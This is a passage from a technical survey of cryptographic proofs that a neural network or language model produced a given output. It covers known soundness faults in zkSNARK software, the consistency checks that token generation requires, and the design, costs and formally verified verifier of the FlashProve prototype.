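The security proof resembles the argument for a boundary between layers. An extractor runs the prover again with newly drawn test data and obtains a second model. If the two models differed, the provider would have opened one commitment in two ways, which the binding property rules out. The models are therefore the same, so the model has passed a test that nobody could have prepared it for.

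The method takes a lot of computation and data. Kang and colleagues needed 163 seconds per proof for their smallest MobileNet. At that rate, 10,000 separate proofs would occupy one machine for about 19 days. The provider also sees the test data during the audit, so the auditor can't reuse it for a later model. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting fresh data each time, hiding the data with further cryptography, or auditing real queries continuously. They have no complete fix for Confidential-DPproof, which has no audit dataset. One idea is for each person to sign their own record, which would stop the provider from inventing or duplicating people.

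In every case, the guarantee applies only to the quantised model and to data from the same source as the test.

### How often proof systems have faults

So far, this has assumed that the software does what its design promises. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 reported vulnerabilities in software for zkSNARKs. Most came from 107 audit reports, and the rest came from public disclosures and bug trackers. They sorted the faults by where they occurred:

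| Part of the system | Faults | Faults that affect soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit (the equations themselves) | 99 | 94 |
| Prover, verifier and setup | 23 | 17 |
| Application around the proof | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler that produces the equations | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

Nearly nine in ten faults could therefore let a verifier accept something false. The other 17 made honest proofs fail or leaked private data. Chaliasos and colleagues caution that many of the reports lacked a working demonstration, so some faults may not have been exploitable. The study also relied on public reports, which over-represent faults that auditors find easily.

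The sample comes mainly from blockchains. It covers systems that process transactions in bulk, private payment systems, and the libraries and frameworks behind them. Chaliasos and colleagues don't name a machine-learning prover among the systems they studied, although they include Halo2, which Kang and colleagues, ezkl and NanoZK all use. The lack of machine-learning cases doesn't show that such provers are safer, since auditors may not have looked at them. According to EZKL's *Security*, an undated documentation page, ezkl had not been audited and came with no security guarantee.

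### Omitted constraints

Of the 99 circuit faults, 95 were missing constraints. The security proof assumes that only a correct run can satisfy the circuit's constraints. If one is missing, the proof system still works correctly, but it proves only that the remaining constraints are satisfied.

The fault is easy to overlook because a circuit program both fills in the cells and lists the equations they must satisfy. Suppose a programmer writes a line in the toy circuit that copies the 3 from the ReLU output to the next layer's input, but forgets the copy constraint between the two cells. Honest runs still fill in the right value, their proofs verify, and ordinary tests pass, but no constraint forces the layers to use the same activation. Chaliasos and colleagues found 14 cases in which a program assigned a value without constraining it.

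Another 25 faults concerned missing constraints on the inputs of reusable components. Some authors had left out a check to save work, expecting another part of the system to do it. A neural network circuit has this risk at every boundary between layers. The ReLU component's author may assume that the previous layer keeps values within 8 bits, while that layer's author assumes that ReLU checks them. The largest group, 34 faults, came from mistakes in translating ordinary program logic into equations. That logic includes fixed-point arithmetic, which quantised networks use throughout.

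Adding the missing equation repairs the circuit, but the new circuit needs new keys, and customers have to stop accepting proofs made with the old ones. Finding the fault is harder. Several tools search for missing constraints, including Picus for circuits written in Circom and Korrekt for Halo2, but those that rely on general-purpose solvers are slowed by the arithmetic of large finite fields. Auditors had used specialised tools in only five of the 75 audits with relevant findings. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest testing circuits with slightly incorrect witnesses. For a neural network, a tester could change one activation at each boundary and check that the circuit rejects every altered run.

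According to Ezkl's documentation, a compiler should make fewer such mistakes than a person who writes each circuit by hand, but missing constraints could still let a false proof through. One faulty compiler rule for ReLU would also affect every compiled network that uses ReLU.

If each layer has its own proof, the equality check may be in the verifier's software instead of a circuit. Chaliasos and colleagues define a proof composition error as a fault in which the logic is spread over several proofs and the verifier fails to enforce the connection between them. A NanoZK verifier would have this fault if it didn't check that neighbouring proofs refer to the same B_l. The survey contains only two composition errors, but that is little evidence of how common they are in layer-by-layer inference, where a single proof may have dozens of boundaries. None of the specialised tools in the survey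 looked for faults in this part of a system.

Nine of the 13 application faults involved unchecked data. A circuit may assume that its public inputs have a certain form and leave the check to the application. For example, the toy circuit modulo 101 treats 103 and 2 as the same number, so the application has to reject numbers outside the permitted range. Without that check, the proof may use a different x from the one the customer sent.

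### Challenges that leave out earlier messages

*Folding Custom Gates with Verifier Input* (2024) states the rule of the Fiat-Shamir transformation that each challenge is a hash of all the values sent so far. The security proof assumes that the prover fixes its data before it learns the challenge, and only this rule ensures that it does.

Sum-check proofs depend on this order for layer consistency. If the hash that produces the multiplier for merging two claims about h_1 leaves out one of the claims, the merged claim no longer protects against a false one. A single circuit has the same problem if the hash that produces β and γ leaves out the committed columns. In both cases, the proof no longer ties one layer to the next, even if the circuit is complete and the hash function is secure.

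*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), a report from the security firm OtterSec, describes this fault in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Ceno and Expander are based on GKR. Jolt combines many sum-check claims using random multipliers, but the hash used to generate those multipliers left out the claims. In Expander, the hash left out the public input, which in an inference proof would include x. OtterSec doesn't mention any affected machine-learning application.

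OtterSec gives several reasons why independent teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave the hashing to the programmer. In a large system, the programmer of one module may assume that another module hashes a value. Every hash takes time, so programmers are tempted to skip values that seem safe to omit. Tests with an honest prover can't detect the omission, because an honest prover never takes advantage of it. Chaliasos and colleagues trace an earlier group of such faults, known as Frozen Heart, to incomplete descriptions in the original papers.

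Each system needed only one or two more lines of code, to hash the missing values before drawing the challenge. All six teams made this fix between October 2025 and March 2026, four of them within a week of the report. A safer design sends every message through one object that hashes it automatically, as Halo2 does. Public data have to be added to the hash explicitly because the prover doesn't send them as part of the proof. In an inference proof, the first hash should therefore cover the architecture, C, x and y.

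### Unfinished trusted setups

Systems such as Groth16 also assume that nobody holds the setup's trapdoor. The setup has a general phase and a second phase for each circuit, and several people contribute randomness in both. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues recorded only one setup fault and knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a zkSNARK system.

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two live Groth16 deployments, neither of which involved machine learning. In both, nobody had contributed to the second phase of the trusted setup, so two parameters that should have been independent still had the same placeholder value, and the proofs guaranteed nothing. Friendly hackers moved more than a million dollars to safety from Foom, a lottery, and an attacker emptied Veil, a small private payment pool.

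A neural network with separate Groth16 proofs has more setups that can be faulty, since each different circuit needs its own second phase. Chaliasos and colleagues note that a combined system is only as trustworthy as its weakest component. If the setup for one layer is faulty, that layer's proof no longer shows that its output follows from its input. If the setup for a link proof is faulty, one layer's output can differ from the next layer's input even when both layer proofs are sound. Recursion doesn't remove the problem if the outermost proof uses Groth16.

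The fix is to complete both phases, publish a record of the contributions and check the final keys. At least one contributor should be independent of the model holder, such as an auditor. zkSecurity admits it could have missed the fault in its own audits, because clients often don't share their deployment scripts, and says it will now insist on reviewing them. A provider can also avoid the problem by choosing a system without a trapdoor, as NanoZK does.

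### Fiat-Shamir and GKR

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that for every hash function, one can design a circuit for which a non-interactive proof based on GKR can make the verifier accept a false statement. This holds even if every challenge depends on the full statement and all earlier messages, as the forum post *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* explains.

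The violated assumption is that the hash function behaves like a random oracle. A real hash function is a short program that a circuit can contain, whereas no one can write a program for a random oracle. Researchers already knew of protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function, though Khovratovich and colleagues point out that those protocols were all designed to fail. GKR, by contrast, is a standard protocol used in practice.

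*Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* lists three features that make the result possible: people use these proofs for general-purpose computations, GKR doesn't require a commitment to the intermediate values, and the private data are large enough to contain a hash value. Sum-check proofs of inference share at least the last two, since a network's weights are private and very large. Without commitments at the boundaries, layer consistency depends entirely on the random challenges.

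The result doesn't make every GKR proof unsafe, because it gives false proofs only for circuits designed around the hash function. It matters most when the model holder also supplies the circuit. A customer should therefore want an independent party to write or review the circuit and finalize it before the model holder proves anything. This removes the opportunity to design the circuit around the hash function, but it doesn't prove that the system is secure.

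An interactive verifier avoids the problem altogether, but nobody else can check the proof later. SafetyNets' guarantee is interactive, so it still holds. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its machine-checked proof covers only the interactive protocol, and a claim about the non-interactive version would need further explicit assumptions.

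Replacing GKR with another proof system may not be enough. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) studies similar limits for R1CS, a format for circuit equations that many zkSNARKs use.

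## 2024 to November 2026: proofs for full-size language models

A language model runs once for each token it writes in a reply. Most of the transformer proofs described so far cover a single run. A proof of a complete reply must also show that the runs are consistent with one another, because a model holder could also substitute data between runs.

### What has to match when a model writes text

Attention already uses the same activation three times. If H is the activation that enters a block, with one row per token, the block computes

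Q = H·W_Q, K = H·W_K, V = H·W_V

These are the queries, keys and values. The model compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. Softmax turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, and the model uses these shares to average the values.

Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 1). Let the query be the first entry, the key the second entry and the value the sum of both. The two keys are equal, so the second token gives each token an attention weight of one half. The values are 4 and 2, so its output is their average, 3. A cheater could use (3, 1) for the first token's query and key but (7, 0) for its value. That value becomes 7 and the output becomes 4.5, even though all three matrix products are correct for their inputs.

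The proof therefore has to show that all three products use the same H. In a sum-check proof, the products produce three claims about H at different points, and the verifier can combine them using random multipliers, as it does for a residual connection. A system based on commitments can use one commitment to H for all three products.

When a model generates a new token, it doesn't recompute the keys and values of the earlier tokens. It stores them in the KV cache and computes only the new token's row. If the prover proves each step separately, the new proof takes the cached rows as inputs without checking how they were computed. In the small example, a cheater could change the first token's stored value from 4 to 8 and get the output 5. This is the same cheat as the splice between two layers, but it happens between two generation steps. To prevent it, the prover can commit to the cache after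 every step and prove that the next cache consists of the committed rows plus one new row. Every layer needs this link because each has its own cache.

Each chosen token must also become part of the next step's input. Suppose the honest reply is "The claim is not valid". Given "The claim is", the model picks "not", and given "The claim is not", it picks "valid". A provider could leave out "not" and its proof, show the customer "The claim is valid", and supply a genuine proof for every word that remains. Tokens are public, so the customer's software can catch this without further cryptography by checking that the input of each proof is the prompt followed by exactly the words shown so far. The proof itself must show that each chosen token follows from the model's scores, either because it has the highest score or because the agreed random seed selects it.

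A prover that waits for the complete reply can avoid most of these links. In typical language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prover can send the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass. All the keys and values then belong to that pass, and there is no cache to match. The proof checks that each token in the reply is the one the model chooses given the text before it. For a prompt of 500 tokens and a reply of 500, one proof covering roughly 1,000 tokens replaces 500 single-step proofs. This works only if the combined pass gives the same numbers as the original step-by-step run. It does with integer arithmetic, but may not with floating-point arithmetic.

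### From GPT-2 to models with billions of weights

Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM in 2024. It uses sum-check for the matrix products and carries claims from the output back towards the input. For the other operations it uses a lookup argument designed to run in parallel on a graphics card.

Softmax is the hardest of these operations, because a single table of exponentials would have to cover an enormous range of scores. Softmax divides e^z, for each score z, by the sum of such terms in its row. If m is the logarithm of that sum, the result is e^(z − m), and its exponent is never positive. The prover can split this exponent into digits and look up each digit separately. For example,

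e^(−0.23) = e^(−0.2) · e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.819 · 0.970 ≈ 0.79

Two tables with ten entries each can replace one table with a hundred. For six digits, six tables with 60 entries in total replace one with a million. The proof also checks that the shares in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding, so the prover can't choose m freely.

Sun and colleagues proved a 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, a rate of between two and three tokens per second. The proof was under 200 kilobytes.

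The systems that followed in 2025 mostly proved inference for smaller models. zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also links the layers with GKR-style sum-check claims. It combines some of the constraints for non-linear layers and rearranges the circuit so that more of the proof can be computed in parallel. It proved GPT-2 inference in less than 25 seconds, compared with 599 seconds for ZKTorch, although the two teams used different hardware. Lagrange's DeepProve also combines sum-check with lookups, and in August 2025 the company announced a proof of a complete GPT-2 inference. The largest model that anyone had proved by November 2026 has about 3,000 times as many weights as GPT-2 Small.

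The protocol in *Maverick* (September 2026; no relation to Meta's model of the same name) splits inference between the server and the customer. The server computes the large matrix products, and the customer's machine computes normalisation, attention and activation functions. The server can't feed a later layer a different activation, because the customer's machine supplies the input to every product. The customer's machine can check each product as it arrives or check them all in one batch at the end.

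This arrangement makes layer consistency easy but doesn't keep the weights secret, because the customer sees the input and output of each matrix product and can solve for them, as in the toy network. In a standard transformer, the two machines must also exchange data about four times per layer for every token, once for the queries, keys and values, once for the attention output, and twice in the MLP. The protocol therefore suits open-weight models and customers with a fast connection to the server.

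### Attestable's unpublished prover

In August 2026, the company Attestable reported proofs for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary on the launch, lists the company's figures. On one H100, a data-centre graphics card from Nvidia, the prover handled 53 tokens per second on a single text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 per second on four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes in size, and a processor checked them in 157 to 648 milliseconds.

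These are Attestable's claims about its own product, and it described them as alpha results. The company didn't name its proof system or say how much memory the prover needs, and by early November it hadn't published its code. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the proof ties one layer to the next, or whether it does so correctly. The verifier's speed isn't evidence of correctness, because omitting a necessary check would also make it faster.

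### FlashProve: what the provider commits to and proves

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a much better documented system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the paper on 2 November with co-authors from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve's proposed uses include letting an outside evaluator confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested, detecting a compromised server, and helping regulators check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

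The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with about 400 billion weights. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only some of its weights, about 17 billion. The prover has to do cryptographic work only for those 17 billion, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models.

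The provider first commits offline to one exact set of weights, which takes about 39 minutes. The customer downloads and keeps the commitment, which is about 6.5 megabytes. For each request, the provider generates one proof that the committed model produced the tokens in the reply. It does this after the reply is complete, so it can process all the tokens in one pass and needs no separate proofs for the KV cache. The prover reads the weights from the computer's main memory in pieces about the size of a layer, so a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough. The computer also needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

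FlashProve's prover works through the model layer by layer, but the customer gets a single proof and doesn't have to check that each layer's output matches the next layer's input. The proof's statement covers the complete computation, from the prompt to the reply. If any layer used an activation that the previous layer didn't produce, and this changed the reply, the statement would be false, and soundness covers this case. The specification therefore has to define a correct run as one in which each layer receives the previous layer's actual output, and the verifier has to enforce that definition.

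### How a proof built from hashes can bind the layers

FlashProve starts from an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover sends long messages and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen entries of each. Hash functions turn this exchange into an ordinary proof file. The prover puts each message into a Merkle tree, sends only the root, and derives the verifier's random choices from hashes, as in the Fiat-Shamir transformation.

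A verifier that read only a few of the activations would usually miss a single false neuron, as in the random-path protocol. Hash-based proofs avoid this by encoding the data before hashing them, so that changing one number changes most of the encoded data.

The toy activation (3, 1) shows how. Its extension is the line 3 − 2t, and the prover can write down the line's values at t = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7:

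3, 1, −1, −3, −5, −7, −9, −11

Changing only the first entry, from 3 to 9, gives the line 9 − 8t:

9, 1, −7, −15, −23, −31, −39, −47

The original vectors differ in one of their two entries, but the encoded ones differ in seven of eight, because two different lines can meet only once. For a vector of n entries, the encoding uses a polynomial of degree below n. If the prover writes down the polynomial's values at 4n points, the encodings of two different vectors differ in more than three quarters of the places. A verifier who compares them at 60 random places has a chance below (1/4)^60, or about 10^−36, of missing the difference.

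The verifier must also check that a message is such an encoding, because a cheater could supply a list of numbers that lies on no low-degree polynomial. Hash-based systems therefore include a low-degree test, which repeatedly folds the list to half its length using a random multiplier and spot-checks each fold. Once the prover has published the roots, the data are fixed, and the equations for neighbouring layers can refer to the same encoded activation. To replace (3, 1) with (7, 0) at one of those layers, the prover would need two different sets of data with the same root.

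This design needs no trusted setup and doesn't rely on discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could solve. NanoZK's commitments would no longer be binding against such a computer, but no known quantum attack breaks good hash functions in the same way. As with other proofs of this family, the security argument normally relies on modeling the hash function as a random oracle.

The proofs are large because every entry that the verifier opens comes with the hashes that connect it to the root. FlashProve's proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, about a hundred times the size of zkLLM's, while the text itself would fit into a few kilobytes.

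Opened entries can also leak the weights, as sum-check messages do, and the usual remedy is random padding. If (3, 1) were a secret pair of weights, the prover could choose a random number r and encode

3 − 2t + r·t·(t − 1)

This still gives 3 and 1 at t = 0 and t = 1, which the prover never opens. At t = 5 it gives −7 + 20r, which reveals nothing to someone who doesn't know r. If the prover opened a second entry, the verifier could eliminate r and learn something about the weights, so one random number protects only one opening. This is probably why a FlashProve commitment covers only about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat the offline step.

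### What the tests on Llama 4 Maverick cost

Anthropic ran the prover on one H100 with 24 processor cores, using a 4-bit version of the weights that a third party had published. Speed depended heavily on how many requests the prover handled at once. The times for batches of one and 64 follow from the speeds:

| Requests per batch, 1,024 tokens each | Tokens per second | Time for the batch |
|---|---|---|
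| 1 | 17.41 | about 1 minute |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 to 226 seconds |
| 64 | 123.31 | about 9 minutes |

Larger batches are probably faster because the prover reads the weights from main memory only once per batch. Anthropic's performance guide lists the batch of 64 as unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards, so 110 tokens per second is the fair figure to quote. At that speed, one card would take more than four years to prove the 16 million requests that a commitment covers, so the 39-minute offline step adds very little to the total time.

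The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token that passes through the model, including those in the prompt. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the proof in the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. A batch of 24 requests therefore took nearly four minutes to verify 24 generated tokens. When the researchers tested proofs that checked every token of the reply, they measured no difference in speed, presumably because the pass has to process all the earlier positions anyway.

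Checking a proof took 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so an ordinary computer might do nearly as well as a server if its single-thread speed and memory are sufficient. The customer needs no graphics card. A 17-second wait is acceptable for an audit or a disputed answer, but inconvenient after every message in a conversation.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of about 72 times the graphics-card time of normal service across runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The baseline was vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running an 8-bit floating-point version of Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s.

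Ticong notes that this baseline measures prompt processing. A graphics card processes a prompt much faster than it generates a reply, because it can handle all the prompt's tokens at once. The ratio should therefore be lower than 72 for a service that mostly generates long replies. A provider that proved everything would still need many times as many cards. At an overhead of 72, it could prove one request in 720 and add 10% to its computing time. Most replies would then come without a proof, so the customer would face the sampling problem from the previous sections unless they could demand a proof for any reply afterwards.

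Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's technical report, that the earlier VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve would need about a minute for a single request of that length, or nine seconds per request in a batch of 24. That is roughly 900 to 5,700 times faster, although different hardware may explain part of the difference.

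The comparison with Attestable is closer. FlashProve processes more tokens per second, but its model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses 17 billion weights per token, while Attestable's model, Gemma, uses 31 billion. Multiplying speed by weights per token gives about 1.9 trillion per second for FlashProve and between 1.6 and 2.4 trillion for Attestable. If Attestable's numbers are right, the two provers do about the same work per second on the same kind of card. Attestable also claims verification at least 26 times faster, and it accepts texts 16 times as long.

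FlashProve's most obvious practical restriction is its limit of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 English words. The provider's instructions, the earlier conversation, the prompt and the reply all have to fit within it, and many requests to a commercial service wouldn't fit. Attention also becomes a larger part of the work in longer texts, because each token has to be compared with more earlier tokens, so the prover's speed at 1,024 tokens doesn't show how fast it would be at 16,000.

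### What the formal proofs cover

Most of the known faults in zkSNARK software are missing checks, which tests with an honest prover don't reveal. FlashProve's developers tried to rule out such faults in the verifier with Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the definitions and assumptions. They used it to state and prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

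The release contains two verifiers. One is a slow reference version written in Lean, which has been proved to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ for everyday use and has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence against common errors, but a cheater would look for an unusual proof that only the C++ verifier accepts, and the tests may not include one. In an important dispute, the parties could check the proof with the Lean verifier.

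Lean can't establish that the theorem's definitions describe the intended network. Suppose the team had defined a correct run of the toy network as two correct layers, but forgotten to require that the second layer's input be the first layer's output. The soundness theorem would be true and Lean would accept its proof, but the verifier would still accept the wrong output, 7, for (2, 1). Somebody has to read the definitions and check them against the intended network, including every residual connection, rounding step and choice of expert.

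The technical paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code each describe FlashProve. Anthropic doesn't promise that they agree, and leaves human auditors to compare them. The repository includes an interactive visualiser to help with the Lean statements. Auditors have much less to read than the full proofs, because Lean checks the individual steps, but they need to understand both the cryptography and the transformer.

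Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's co-authors, had reached a similar view in an earlier project. His *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to translate the main theorems behind VEIL into Lean. VEIL is a compiler that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems, and its security depends on thirty pages of arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Dalal considered the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for thorough review.

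The prover has not been formally verified. This doesn't matter much for the customer, because a sound verifier rejects false statements whatever program produced the proof. The provider faces more risk, because a bug that made the prover reuse random padding, for example, could cause the proofs to reveal the weights even though the protocol is zero-knowledge as designed. The prover's running time may also leak information about the weights, and Anthropic left protection against this out of the release. FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture either.

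### An integer model behind a floating-point service

FlashProve proves what an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick would output if it always chose the highest-scoring token. Commercial services normally run floating-point versions, and many choose tokens partly at random, so even an honest provider's replies may differ from the integer model's.

The differences begin with small rounding errors. Suppose the floating-point model gives "large" a score of 10.02 and "big" a score of 10.01, while the integer model rounds slightly differently and gives them 10.01 and 10.02. The floating-point model then writes "large" and the integer model writes "big", so an exact check fails at that position even though the two models are almost identical.

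Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point inference matched the integer model's choices at every position. This suggests that fewer than about 2% of such replies would pass an exact check. The researchers only scored these replies and didn't generate full cryptographic proofs for them.

The two versions could still write similar text. If they agreed on 99% of tokens, independently at each position, a 500-token reply would match completely with a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Among 192 replies, we would then expect one or two matches, and finding none would be unsurprising. A customer therefore can't use this result to tell an honest floating-point service from a provider that has substituted another model, and one who treated every mismatch as fraud would accuse honest providers almost every time.

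A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model and always choosing the token with the highest score. The customer then gets exactly the text the proof covers. But the provider has to give up random sampling, run different software from the rest of the industry, and convince customers that the integer version is good enough. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and according to the repository, the code is an unmaintained research artefact.

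The alternative is a looser scoring policy, which might accept any token whose score is close enough to the highest one. Honest replies computed in floating point would then pass much more often, but the proof would show only that the reply is plausible under the committed model, not that the model generated it.

The slack lets a dishonest provider choose whichever passing reply suits it. If two tokens are acceptable at each of 100 positions, up to 2^100 replies could pass. In the insurance example, "approved" and "denied" would both be acceptable if their scores were nearly equal, so the company could choose the outcome. A cheaper model that resembles the committed one might also produce replies within the permitted range. Using it would save the provider nothing on replies it has to prove, since each proof still requires running the committed model, but it would save money on replies that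 nobody challenges.

This freedom differs from the small layer errors that Zamir analysed. Inside the proof, the integer arithmetic is exact and every layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so errors cannot build up across layers. The tolerance applies only to the comparison between the model's final scores and the published text. The remaining assurance depends on how often the policy accepts replies from other models. A tester could measure this by scoring replies from a smaller model, a more heavily quantised copy and a fine-tuned version against the same commitment.
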